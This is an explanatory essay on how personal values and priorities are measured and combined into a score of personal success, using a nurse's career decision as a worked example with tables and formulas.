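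Status does not fully cover mastery, although colleagues often admire skill. Anderson and colleagues stress that status depends on how useful a person *appears*. Groups sometimes give high status to people who are confident but not very good. If Maya measured her progress by her reputation, she could score well while her clinical skills declined. That decline would matter to her patients, and to her if she values being good at her job.

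Suppose that two years after opening the practice, she scores well on status, freedom, joy and security. Patients praise her, she chooses her hours, she enjoys most days and the rent is never in doubt. By a measure built on her four words, she has succeeded. But she has also developed a bad back, sees her daughter mainly at breakfast and has stopped taking the patients who need long appointments, who used to make her work meaningful to her.

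She would have had some warning from a drop in joy, because people in pain or short of company usually enjoy life less. Tay and Diener found that social support went with pleasant feelings, so loneliness would probably affect her mood before long. But she couldn't tell from her mood alone whether to see a doctor or ring a friend. Some losses might not affect her mood at all. If the patients she turned away got worse care elsewhere, she could go on enjoying her days without ever hearing about it.

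## How one person's priorities are measured

Maya's four words describe what she wants, but not how much of one value she would give up for another. To measure this, researchers ask people to rate values, rank them, choose the most and least important from small sets, or divide a fixed number of points among them. These tasks produce different kinds of numbers, so Maya could answer all of them honestly and appear to have different priorities in each.

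### Rating portraits of other people

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire measures people's values without mentioning them. Respondents read short descriptions of people and answer "How much like you is this person?" One portrait reads: "Being very successful is important to her. She likes to impress other people." The six answers run from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", and researchers usually score them from 1 to 6. A person's score for a value is the average of their answers to the portraits for that value.

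In an older questionnaire, people rated abstract terms such as "equality" as guiding principles in their lives. This assumes they have already put their values into words, as *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) notes. With portraits, they only have to recognise themselves in someone else. According to *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023), the designers simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. They also chose to ask how much a stranger resembles Maya, so that she considers only what the portrait mentions. If she had to say how much she resembles the stranger, she might start thinking about everything else she knows about herself and overlook the similarity.

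No answer to the portrait quoted above would be right for Maya if she wants to be very successful but dislikes people who try to impress others. The newest version of the questionnaire has only one sentence per portrait, partly to avoid this problem.

Ratings let people say that two things matter equally, which is sometimes true, but also that everything matters. Soutar (2021) lists the latter among the main weaknesses of rating scales, along with the temptation to give answers that sound good.

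The scores are also less precise for one person than for a group. When Israeli students repeated the questionnaire after two weeks, the correlation between their first and second scores ranged from 0.66 for self-direction to 0.88 for security. In a sample of Israeli students, self-direction scores had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 0.87 points. Together, these figures suggest that one student's score typically moved by about 0.7 of a point between sittings:

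0.87 × √(2 × (1 − 0.66)) ≈ 0.72

If Maya scores one point higher on self-direction than on hedonism, the order could reverse if she took the test again. A three-point gap is much less likely to reverse.

High scores seem to be steadier over time than low ones. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports that people's ratings of concern about animals had an overall correlation over time of 0.75, but the correlation was 0.90 towards the top of the range and only 0.41 towards the bottom. Most of the other values showed the same pattern. An assessor can therefore probably rely more on what Maya says she cares about most than on how she rates the things she cares little about.

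### Ranking and best-worst choices

Ranking prevents people from calling every value important. Maya would put freedom first and status last, but she would also have to put joy or security second, even if she couldn't choose between them. A ranking also doesn't show how much more one value matters than the next. Her first choice might matter slightly more to her than her second, or far more than anything else on the list.

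According to *Review of Best-Worst Scaling Method*, people often struggle to rank more than seven items, and their rankings of long lists tend to change when they repeat the task. Rokeach's respondents had to rank two lists of 18 values each. A ranking also can't measure a value that isn't on the list. In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) could build measures for only eight of Schwartz's ten values from Rokeach's items, with none for power or tradition.

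*Best-worst scaling*, which Jordan Louviere invented in the 1980s, splits the task into easier ones. Respondents see a few items at a time and choose the most and least important. A simple score for an item is the number of times a respondent chose it as most important minus the number of times they chose it as least important. Suppose Maya sees every possible set of three from her four values.

| Set | Most important | Least important |
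|---|---|---|
| Freedom, joy, security | Freedom | Joy |
| Freedom, joy, status | Freedom | Status |
| Freedom, security, status | Freedom | Status |
| Joy, security, status | Joy | Status |

Freedom scores +3 and status −3. Joy scores 0, because she chose it once as best and once as worst, and security also scores 0. Her choices were slightly inconsistent, since she favored security over joy in the first set and joy over security in the last. This suggests that the two matter about equally to her, which a ranking would not have shown.

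Lee, Sneddon and colleagues built a best-worst questionnaire for the nineteen values in Schwartz's theory. Their three studies in *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach*, with 784, 439 and 383 participants, also supported the theory.

Researchers still disagree about whether ratings or rankings measure values better. Krosnick and Alwin (*A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*) note that some researchers prefer rankings, while Maio, Roese and colleagues (*Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, 1996) present evidence that ratings are more valid. Soutar reports that both methods put values in a similar order but produce different correlations between them. The difference in correlations matters a lot to someone studying how values relate to each other across many people, but less to Maya, who mainly wants to know what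 comes first.

### What centring removes

*Centring* means subtracting a person's average rating from each of their ratings. Like the relative scores for life goals, it corrects for people's habit of rating everything high. Suppose Maya and Ben, another nurse on her ward, rate the same four values from 1 to 6.

| | Freedom | Joy | Security | Status | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's ratings | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.75 |
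| Ben's ratings | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Either nurse, centred | +1.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −1.75 | 0 |

Ben's ratings are all one point lower than Maya's, so their centred profiles are identical. Centring is the right correction if Ben is just more reluctant to tick "very much like me", but it removes a real difference if he cares less about all four things. Best-worst scores have the same limitation, because Ben would make the same choices as Maya.

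Schwartz favours centring because he thinks that people act on trade-offs between values, so what counts is how important a value is compared with the others. Researchers subtract a person's average over all the questions (21 in the European Social Survey's version) rather than the average of four chosen values, which can change the result considerably. Suppose Maya and Ben both average 4.4 over the full questionnaire, with Ben's average raised by how deeply he cares about family and tradition. Freedom then scores +1.6 for Maya and +0.6 for Ben, and joy scores +0.6 for her and −0.4 for him. They looked identical on the four chosen values only because those four left out family and tradition, which Ben cares about most.

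Centring also makes it impossible for all of a person's scores to rise together. If Maya comes to care more about joy and rates it 6 instead of 5, her average over the four values rises to 5, and her centred score for freedom falls from 1.25 to 1, although she cares about freedom as much as before. The same arithmetic creates negative correlations between values. If researchers centre ten equally variable values on each person's average, the correlations between them must average −1/9 (about −0.11), even if none of the values conflict.

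Borg and Bardi argue that a person's average rating may show how strongly values guide her life in general. They tested this on survey answers from 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. The average rating had correlations of 0.14 to 0.24 with answers to five questions about well-being, such as whether people felt they had a sense of direction. Centring reversed some results. People who gave security a high rating were slightly more likely to report a sense of direction (a correlation of 0.07), but those who rated it highly compared with their other values were slightly less likely to (−0.08).

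The correlations with well-being don't settle what the average rating means, since people who rate everything generously would produce them too. For one person, asking is simpler than applying a statistical correction. Someone could ask Ben whether he really cares less than Maya about losing his free weekends or just doesn't like to make a fuss.

### From a profile to weights

A centred profile doesn't show how much weight each value should have in an overall score. If Maya's −1.75 for status were used as a weight, a colleague's admiration would lower her overall score. Adding a large enough constant to every score makes them all positive, but the resulting weights depend on the constant. Each row of this table adds up to 100, apart from rounding.

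| | Freedom | Joy | Security | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred scores plus 2 | 41 | 28 | 28 | 3 |
| Centred scores plus 10 | 28 | 26 | 26 | 21 |
| Original ratings | 32 | 26 | 26 | 16 |
| Points Maya assigns herself | 40 | 25 | 25 | 10 |

Status has a weight of 3 in the first row and 21 in the second, and Maya's answers give no reason to prefer either constant. Using her original ratings as weights avoids choosing a constant, but the ratios between them depend on the arbitrary choice to start the scale at 1. She rated freedom 6 and status 3, so freedom would count twice as much. If researchers had numbered the same six answers from 0 to 5, her ratings would have been 5 and 2, and freedom would count two and a half times as much as status.

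For the last row, Maya divided 100 points among the four values. This task comes closest to having her assign weights, because giving freedom 40 points and status 10 means freedom counts four times as much. The points also show that she cares less about status than her rating suggested.

Many people find the task hard, however. According to Quirk's, a market research magazine, the results can be noisy and respondents have difficulty with more than about ten items. So Maya can divide her points among four values, but probably not among nineteen. The wording of the list may matter too. If two cards, "my own hours" and "my own methods", replaced freedom, she might well give them more than 40 points in total.

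Everyone has the same 100 points, so this method also can't show that Maya cares more about everything than Ben does. The points don't specify how much freedom or status is at stake, which matters when someone combines the points with what Maya has attained.

### Starting from the person's own goals

All these methods begin with someone else's list, but in the 1980s the psychologists Robert Emmons and Brian Little each developed one that begins with the person's own goals. Emmons studied *personal strivings*, the things a person typically tries to do. People complete the sentence "I typically try to..." repeatedly, then rate each striving on qualities such as importance and likelihood of success. Maya might write "make time for patients who are frightened" or "avoid owing anyone money".

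Little's *personal projects* are usually more concrete and have a clearer end point, such as finishing a course or repainting a kitchen. People list their current projects and rate them on qualities such as importance, difficulty, enjoyment and progress. They can also judge how each project affects the others. Here are invented judgements for three of Maya's projects, on a scale from −2 (very harmful) to +2 (very helpful).

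| Effect of this project | on the practice | on suppers | on the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening her own practice | | +1 | −1 |
| Weekday suppers with her daughter | −1 | | −2 |
| Finishing a prescribing course | +2 | −2 | |

The worst conflict is between the course and the suppers. It has little to do with freedom and security, so Schwartz's circle couldn't have revealed it. It will end when the course does. The method also shows Maya something she can change, for instance by spreading the course over two years.

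Unlike a standard questionnaire, these methods make it hard to compare people. If Ben's projects are learning the bass and persuading his mother to move closer, nobody can tell from their lists whether he values freedom more than Maya does. Researchers can compare the ratings, such as how difficult people find their projects on average, or sort the projects into the categories of a taxonomy. But sorting requires judgement. Making time for frightened patients could be an example of benevolence, of pride in good nursing, or of Maya's resistance to a manager who wants shorter appointments.

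People also leave things out of their own lists, as Maya did with company. A worksheet like Ford's can help her notice what she left out, but she should probably write her own list first, or she might repeat the worksheet's categories.

### Do people act on the values they report?

In *Values and Behavior* (2003), Bardi and Schwartz compared the ten values with everyday behaviours that express them. The second column of this table gives their conclusions, and the other columns give correlations from three studies that Schwartz describes. The participants were 90 people in Israel who played a game about sharing money, 2,849 Italian voters, and 1,244 French people who reported their political activities over the past year.

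| Value | Link with everyday behaviour | Cooperating in the game | Voting centre-right | Political activism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Strong | −0.08 | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| Tradition | Strong | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.16 |
| Self-direction | Moderate | 0.06 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| Hedonism | Moderate | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Power | Moderate | −0.37 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Universalism | Moderate | 0.32 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
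| Achievement | Marginal | −0.19 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Benevolence | Marginal | 0.38 | −0.18 | 0.10 |
| Conformity | Marginal | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.19 |
| Security | Marginal | −0.08 | 0.20 | −0.31 |

Even the largest correlation, 0.38, leaves about 86 per cent of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Combinations of values can predict behaviour better than single values. In the game, 87 per cent of the people who rated benevolence highly and power low chose to cooperate, compared with 35 to 43 per cent in the other three groups. Those groups must have been small, with only 90 people in total, but the result supports Schwartz's view that people act on trade-offs between values. In the Italian study, values explained almost three times as much of the variation in voting as the Big Five personality traits did.

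People who give a value higher priority tend to act on it more. In a later study in Russia, *Values and behavior*, 18 of the 19 values correlated more strongly with the behaviour chosen to express them than with any other behaviour.

#### Why the links are often weak

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure hides some of the influence of values. Suppose nearly every nurse on Maya's ward helps a colleague who has fallen behind, because refusing would look bad. Helping is then a poor measure of who values benevolence. This could explain why benevolence had only a marginal link with everyday behaviour but the highest correlation in the game, where players didn't know who their partner was. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* similarly reports that values were much more closely linked to empathy among men than among women, who are expected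 to be empathetic whatever their values.

The explanation is plausible, but it can't be the only one, because people also lack the money or time to act on their values, and a single act has many causes. Averaging over many acts reduces the influence of those other causes. If each act correlates with a value at only 0.1, and the acts correlate with one another at 0.1, the average of twenty acts correlates with the value at about 0.26. We can therefore learn almost nothing about Maya's values from her choice of shift on one Tuesday, but we may learn quite a lot from her choices over a year.

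Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, found that a value was more closely linked to behaviour among people who considered it important. A correlation averaged across all participants may therefore underestimate how well Maya's top priority predicts what she does. But the participants reported their own behaviour. Someone who likes to think of herself as adventurous may exaggerate both how much she values excitement and how often she seeks it, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

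These correlations don't show that values cause behaviour. Better evidence comes from experiments by Verplanken and Holland, who found that bringing values to people's minds affected what they did if those values were already important to them.

### When words and actions disagree

People tend to think they have better values than others. Elster, Bardi and colleagues (2026), in *On being better than average in values*, asked adults in three countries to rate their own values and those of most other people. On a scale from 1 to 6, Americans gave themselves an average of 5.06 for benevolence and other people 4.54. For power, they gave themselves 2.99 and others 4.07. In Malaysia, the gap was similar for power but almost absent for benevolence.

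This looks like wishful self-description, but people could also be right about themselves and too cynical about everyone else. Elster and colleagues favour something close to the second explanation, citing earlier research that found little sign of people distorting their values to look good. That finding is less reassuring about sincere mistakes, which are harder to detect than deliberate distortion because the person believes what she says. Elster and colleagues also report that people judge the values of close friends and family fairly accurately, so a friend could usefully check Maya's answers by filling in the portraits on her behalf, though the friend might share Maya's flattering picture of herself.

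Behaviour can reveal things Maya wouldn't put on a questionnaire. She gave status only 10 points, yet she might reread a consultant's letter of praise several times and volunteer for every committee her old classmate sits on. She might sincerely believe she does this for the patients. A diary of how she spent her time would at least give her a reason to ask whether status matters more to her than she reported.

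Questionnaires can reveal wishes that a person's behaviour hides. Maya has spent ten years in a salaried job, perhaps because she had a small child and no savings, but an observer could reasonably conclude that she values security most. *The effect of counterfactual treatment on the consistency between ethnic minority values* lists financial pressure, lack of time, institutions and restricted choice among the things that stop people from acting on their values.

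The same value can also lead to different behaviour in different places. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* gives the example of Turkish people, who value equality as much as people elsewhere do but attach less importance to equality between men and women. A psychologist or AI system that infers values from behaviour needs to know what an act means to the person who does it.

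If Maya's points and her diary don't match, neither is automatically the better measure of her priorities. She might give freedom 40 points but keep accepting extra shifts on her days off. She may need the money, find it hard to refuse, or care less about free time than she thought. She could test this by asking herself what she would do next month if the rent were already paid.

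## How value scores are combined into a measure of personal success

The simplest way to turn Maya's priorities into one number is to multiply how far she has realised each value by the weight she gives it, and add up the results:

S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄

Each *a* is her attainment of a value, scored here from 0 to 10, and each *w* is that value's weight. The weights are the 100 points she divided among her four values, rescaled to add up to 1. Her scores for the hospital describe her life now, while those for the practice are her best guess at what her life would be like a year after opening.

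| | Weight | Staying at the hospital | Own practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.40 | 4 | 9 |
| Joy | 0.25 | 5 | 7 |
| Security | 0.25 | 9 | 3 |
| Status | 0.10 | 6 | 5 |
| **Score with equal weights** | | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| **Score with Maya's weights** | | 5.70 | 6.60 |

The options tie with equal weights, so the practice's lead of 0.90 comes entirely from her weights. If she gave security 35 points instead of 25 and reduced the other weights in proportion, the two options would score about the same. The lead also depends on her forecast. If freedom in the practice turned out to be 6 instead of 9, the practice would score 5.40 and she would have done better to stay.

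### What a point is worth

Adding up the products assumes that Maya can use one scale to measure how well she attains quite different values, and that a gain in one value can make up for a loss in another. With her weights, one extra point of freedom makes up for losing 1.6 points of security, whether security falls from 9 to 7.4 or from 1.6 to 0.

The weights also depend on what the ends of each scale mean. If 0 for security means that Maya sometimes pays a bill late, a fall from 9 to 3 is a nuisance. If 0 means that she and her daughter lose their home, the same fall is far more serious, and a weight of 0.25 may be much too low. Nobody told Maya what 0 meant when she divided her points.

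*Swing weighting*, a standard technique in decision analysis, deals with this problem by asking about the whole range. *A new method for valuing health* describes the steps. The person first picks the value she would most like to move from its worst level to its best, and rates that swing 100. She then rates the other swings against it. Suppose Maya gives 100 to freedom, 90 to security, 60 to joy and 25 to status. Dividing each by their total of 275 gives weights of 0.36, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.09, and the practice now leads by only 0.20. Maya still cares about the same things, but she has now thought about what losing her security would involve.

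Comparing people's totals also assumes that a given rating means the same thing for everyone. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* points out that a step from 6 to 7 on a life satisfaction scale may not be the same improvement for two people. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked questions that have the same objective answer for everyone and found that people use rating scales differently. Maya can avoid most of this difficulty if she compares only her own options, as long as her standards don't change between ratings.

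### When a gain shouldn't make up for a loss

Some losses seem too serious for gains elsewhere to offset. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* gives the example of people who receive care at home. Abuse and neglect are illegal whatever goals a person has set, so an evaluator can't let progress toward those goals make up for mistreatment.

Other rules for combining scores limit how far one value can make up for another. The strictest uses only the lowest score as the measure of success. Maya's lowest score is 4 at the hospital, for freedom, and 3 in the practice, for security, so this rule favours staying at the hospital. However, it ignores her weights. If status were her lowest score, it would determine the result, even though she gave it only 10 points out of 100.

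A *geometric mean* is less extreme. Instead of adding weighted scores, it multiplies the scores together after raising each to the power of its weight:

S = a₁^w₁ × a₂^w₂ × a₃^w₃ × a₄^w₄

The geometric mean is about 5.4 for the hospital and 6.1 for the practice. It responds to proportional changes, so a fall in a value's score from 2 to 1 lowers the mean by the same proportion as a fall from 8 to 4. If Maya's security in the practice were 1 instead of 3, the weighted sum would still favour the practice, by 6.10 to 5.70, but the geometric mean would favour the hospital, by 5.4 to 4.6. The method needs a meaningful zero, because a zero on any value makes the whole score zero, but few people could say what a complete absence of joy or status would be.

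Maya could also set a minimum. If she requires a security score of at least 4, she would reject the practice, which scores 3, however much freedom it offers. Many people think about rent and food this way, but a minimum can let a small difference decide the outcome, since the practice would be acceptable at 4.0 but not at 3.9.

| Rule | Staying at the hospital | Own practice |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6.0 | 6.0 |
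| Maya's weights | 5.70 | 6.60 |
| Geometric mean, Maya's weights | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Worst value | 4 | 3 |
| Maya's weights, security at least 4 | 5.70 | Not acceptable |

The choice of rule depends on how willing Maya is to accept a serious loss in one part of her life, so calculation can't settle it. The disagreement between the rules is still useful because it comes almost entirely from her low score for security, which she may be able to raise. If the hospital kept her on for one shift a week, her freedom score in the practice would fall to 8 and her security score would rise to 5. The weighted sum would then be 6.70, the geometric mean about 6.6 and the worst value 5. Under every rule in the table, this arrangement scores higher than staying.

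### Goal attainment scaling

Scores from 0 to 10 are vague, so Maya might struggle to explain why her freedom is a 4 and not a 5. In 1968, Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced *goal attainment scaling* for mental health services, where patients wanted things too varied for a standard questionnaire to cover. The patient and the clinician agree on a few goals and describe in advance five levels of success for each. *Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling* gives the usual labels, from −2 for a result much worse than expected to +2 for one much better. Here are two invented goals for Maya's first year in the practice.

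| Level | Weekday suppers with her daughter | Months of rent in savings |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 (expected) | 3 | 2 |
| +1 | 4 | 3 |
| +2 | 5 | 4 or more |

At the end of the year, she manages four suppers a week and has saved two months' rent, so she scores +1 and 0. A formula turns the scores *x* and their weights *w* into a single figure called a T-score:

T = 50 + 10 Σwx ÷ √((1 − ρ)Σw² + ρ(Σw)²)

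The symbol ρ stands for the assumed correlation between a person's scores on different goals, usually 0.3. The square root is then the standard deviation of the weighted total, provided that scores on each goal have a standard deviation of 1. If people also do as well as expected on average, T-scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. With two equally weighted goals, Maya gets:

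T = 50 + 10 × (1 + 0) ÷ √(0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4) ≈ 56.2

Unlike the weighted sum, a T-score measures success against expectations. If Maya had expected only one supper a week and set her levels accordingly, the same four suppers might have scored +2 and raised her T-score to 62.4, even though her evenings with her daughter would have been no better.

The number of goals also affects the T-score. Someone who scores +1 on a single goal gets a T-score of 60, while someone who scores +1 on each of five equally weighted goals gets about 65. This makes sense statistically, because beating expectations on five goals is rarer than beating them on one, but the T-score therefore measures how unusual a person's results are, not how good they are.

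*Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling* lists the main weaknesses found in a review by Krasny-Pacini and colleagues, including subjective scoring and goals that are too easy, too hard or irrelevant to the patient's condition. The steps between levels may also be unequal. For example, Maya's first month of savings protects her from eviction and the fourth adds much less, but each counts as one level. For an individual, the separate scores are probably more useful than the T-score, because they show which goal needs attention.

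Some versions also complicate the weights. *Individualized Remotely Supervised Motor Activity Programs Promote Rehabilitation Goal Achievement*, a study of people with Rett syndrome, a genetic disorder that severely impairs movement, describes weights from 1 to 3 that reflect both a goal's importance and how hard the team expected it to be. A weight of 3 could therefore mean that a goal is very important or merely difficult. The study also sensibly changed the levels by putting the patient's starting point at −1, which left −2 free for recording a decline.

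#### Use in trials

Researchers have used goal attainment scaling in stroke rehabilitation, back pain, dementia care and drug trials. It appeals mainly because it picks up changes that standard tests miss. *A systematic review of goal attainment scaling implementation practices by caregivers* cites a study in long-term care where it was the most responsive of several measures, with an effect size of 1.29, which is very large by the standards of clinical research. Some of this advantage must come from measuring only what the treatment targeted, and the people who helped choose the goals may also want to see progress.

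A comparison group helps show whether a treatment brings people closer to their goals, but only if its members set goals too. *Setting individualised goals for people living with dementia and their family carers* found eleven randomised trials with goal-based measures. Six used goal attainment scaling, but three of those used it only in the treated group or as part of the treatment, so they can't provide this comparison.

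A trial of heart rehabilitation by mobile phone was designed more carefully. According to *Goal Attainment Among Older Adults With Ischemic Heart Disease*, each patient set one goal for the next three months before researchers assigned anyone to a group, so nobody could give the treated patients easier goals. The team also checked that each scale was clear and clinically relevant. Maya has no comparison group, but she can still write down her levels before she opens the practice and ask a friend whether they seem too easy.

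### Letting the person choose what counts

Goal attainment scaling starts from what someone wants to change, so it can overlook parts of her life that are already going well. The *Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life*, or SEIQoL, asks about her life as a whole. In the shorter version, a person names the five areas of life that matter most to her and rates how each is going from 0 (worst possible) to 100 (best possible). *Comparison of two instruments for measurement of quality of life* describes the last step, in which she resizes the slices of a coloured pie chart to show how important each area is. The slices add up to 100 per cent. Maya's answers might look like this.

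| Area | Share of the pie | Rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her daughter | 30% | 70 | 21.0 |
| Freedom at work | 25% | 40 | 10.0 |
| Health | 20% | 60 | 12.0 |
| Money | 15% | 85 | 12.75 |
| Friends | 10% | 30 | 3.0 |
| **Index** | | | **58.75** |

The index is the same weighted sum as before, but when asked about her whole life, she also named her daughter, her health and her friends, which were not among her four words. The index still depends on what comes to mind. If she had forgotten her friends and named her garden instead, with a rating of 80, the index would be 63.75, even though she would be just as lonely.

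Different people's totals also add up different things. *Individual quality of life in spousal ALS patient-caregiver dyads* used SEIQoL with people who have ALS, a fatal disease of the motor nerves, and with the spouses who care for them. It warns that the index may not reflect the quality of life of such patients as a group, but considers the method valuable for finding out what contributes to one person's well-being. Maya's table is likewise more informative than her total of 58.75.

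The *Valued Living Questionnaire* measures how consistently people act on their values. Kelly Wilson and colleagues developed it for acceptance and commitment therapy, which encourages people to act on what matters to them even when this is uncomfortable. The questionnaire covers ten areas of life, such as parenting, friendship, work and physical health. People rate each area from 1 to 10 for importance, and again for how consistently they have acted on it in the past week. The overall score is usually calculated by multiplying the two ratings for each area and averaging the products.

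Multiplying a value's importance score by its recent action score hides mismatches between the two, which are what a therapist most wants to find. Suppose Maya rates friendship 9 for importance and 3 for action, and work 3 for importance and 9 for action. Both products are 27, even though she is neglecting friendship, which matters deeply to her, and spending her week on work, which matters much less. Subtracting action from importance distinguishes the two, giving +6 for friendship and −6 for work.

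Acting on a value is also different from attaining it. Maya could ring her friends every evening and find that they have lost interest, or do nothing for her health and stay well. The questionnaire is therefore more useful for deciding what to do differently next week than for judging how well her life is going.

### Do importance weights make any difference?

In 2001, the psychologists Tom Trauer and Andrew Mackinnon argued that multiplying satisfaction by importance is undesirable and unnecessary. It is undesirable partly because both ratings contain errors, which multiplying can make worse. The results also depend on how researchers number the answers, as in the example that used Maya's ratings as weights.

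Trauer and Mackinnon argue that weights are unnecessary because questionnaires already cover only things that matter to nearly everyone. The psychologist Edwin Locke similarly proposed that satisfaction ratings already reflect importance. Maya would be furious about losing control of her hours but only mildly annoyed about losing a title, so she would rate the two losses very differently. Weighting those ratings would count importance twice. If Locke is right, it is better to weight descriptions of her situation, such as how many of her shifts she chose, than her feelings about it.

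Wu and Yao, in *Do We Need to Weight Satisfaction Scores with Importance Ratings*, objected that Trauer and Mackinnon had offered no data. Many later tests had between 90 and 241 participants, too few to settle the question. Rohrer and Schmukle (2018), in *Individual Importance Weighting of Domain Satisfaction Ratings does Not Increase Validity*, used a much larger American survey, in which 5,049 adults rated their satisfaction with ten areas of life and the importance of each. The respondents also answered five questions about their satisfaction with life overall.

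A plain total of the ten satisfaction ratings correlated with overall life satisfaction at 0.695. Weighting each rating by that person's own importance ratings raised the correlation only to 0.699, and giving everyone the same average weights produced 0.698. Rohrer and Schmukle then used a regression to test whether satisfaction with an area was more strongly linked to life satisfaction among people who considered the area important. Tested on people it had not been fitted to, the model explained about 0.01 of a percentage point more of the variation in life satisfaction when it included individual importance.

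This is strong evidence that importance ratings of this kind add almost nothing to the prediction. One reason is that people hardly differed in what they called important. All ten areas averaged above "very important", and 97 per cent of people rated family life as very or extremely important. People who were satisfied with one area also tended to be satisfied with the others, so changing the weights made little difference to how people ranked. The weighted and unweighted totals correlated at 0.993.

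Religious faith was the only area for which the analysis clearly showed that importance strengthened the area's link to life satisfaction. It was also the area whose importance people disagreed about most. Importance ratings might be more useful if questionnaires included more things that some people don't care about. In one earlier study, for instance, students rated their satisfaction with the university's basketball team.

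Unlike in the survey, Maya's weights determine which option scores higher, because her two options have the same unweighted total but very different profiles. The weights must differ enough between her values to separate the options clearly. On the survey's scale, she might have rated freedom, joy and security "extremely important" (4) and status "very important" (3). The hospital would then score 6.00 and the practice 6.07, a difference too small to act on.

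#### Is life satisfaction the right test?

These studies judge weights by how well they predict life satisfaction. According to *A multidimensional understanding of prosperity and well-being at country level*, the case for relying on that measure is that people can take every part of their lives into account when they answer. But if Maya's own verdict is the best measure of how she is doing, she can just give it, and nobody needs to calculate a score from her values. A score is worth calculating only if it can add to her verdict or correct it. In that case, weights that don't predict her verdict any better aren't necessarily wrong.

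Rohrer and Schmukle themselves note that people may exaggerate the importance of some things, such as income, when they judge their lives as a whole. They suggest testing weighted scores against other evidence too. For Maya, that could include what her friends observe and whether she would make the same choice again.

### Weights from choices

Economists often prefer to judge how important things are to people by what they would give up, rather than by asking them directly. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (working paper 2012, journal article 2014), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues used hypothetical choices to estimate weights. They collected 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, and recruited a varied but not representative sample of American adults online. The main analysis covers 4,608 people.

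Each person compared pairs of options for the next four years. One option might offer slightly better health and the other much more free time, with everything else equal. The options differed in two to six randomly chosen aspects, and people indicated how strongly they preferred one. A regression across many such choices can estimate how much each aspect affected people's preferences. A coefficient of 0.46 means that switching an aspect from "much higher" in one option to "much higher" in the other moved the answer by 46 per cent of the scale. These are some of the results for personal choices.

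| Aspect | Coefficient | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being of you and your family | 0.46 | 1 |
| Your family's happiness | 0.43 | 2 |
| Your health | 0.42 | 3 |
| Being a good person and living by your values | 0.40 | 4 |
| Quality of family relationships | 0.37 | 5 |
| Financial security | 0.34 | 6 |
| Having many options and the freedom to choose | 0.32 | 9 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.31 | 11 |
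| Enjoying life | 0.29 | 19 |
| Social status | Near zero or below | Near the bottom |

Two of Maya's concerns, security and freedom, rank close to the top. Status ranks very low, as do power over others, high relative income and fame after death. This is hard to reconcile with other evidence that people will pay for status. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that their participants reported the preferences they would like to have. They see this as only partly a fault, since a person's considered preferences may be a better guide to what is good for her than her impulses. Still, it would be unwise to conclude that Maya doesn't need anyone's respect.

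Averages like these are a poor substitute for her own weights. If we weight her attainment scores by the coefficients for financial security, freedom and enjoyment, and give status a weight of zero, the practice leads by only about 0.15. Benjamin and colleagues accept that pooling different people's answers is hard to justify in theory. They did it because estimating each person's weights would have required a much longer survey.

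#### Small steps and large ones

In their theory, a weight is the benefit of a little more of something, given what the person has now. If U is how well off she is, then for small changes

ΔU ≈ Σ (∂U/∂a) × Δa

where ∂U/∂a is the weight of a value and Δa is the change in its attainment. Weights of this kind depend on a person's circumstances.

Opening a practice is a large change. Suppose, as economists usually do, that the more freedom and the less security Maya has, the less security she would give up for another point of freedom. Her present weights then overstate the value of large moves. If the practice scored lower than the hospital on these weights, she could be confident that it was worse. But it scores higher, so it could be better or worse for her.

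She can check by imagining that she has already moved to the practice. With freedom at 9 and security at 3, a little more security might matter a great deal to her, and her weights for freedom, joy, security and status could become 0.20, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.10. The practice would then score 5.2 and the hospital 6.9. Each job scores higher with the weights she would use while in the other job, even though her values may not have changed, so neither set of weights can settle the decision. If the practice had still scored higher with the new weights, she would have had a much stronger reason to open it.

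The theory also requires a list that leaves nothing out and counts nothing twice. Benjamin and colleagues propose a way to detect overlap. Suppose Maya would give up one point of security for either slightly better control of her hours or slightly freer weekends. If she would give up only 1.4 points for both, the two overlap, and an index that included each at full weight would overstate her freedom.

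#### A million choices

*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) later addressed some of these limitations. The survey collected more than a million choices from 3,358 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants first rated 126 aspects of their lives from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes from those ratings. For example, someone might choose between raising her health from 58 to 62 and raising her financial security from 40 to 43. This ties each weight to the person's present situation and to a specific number of points.

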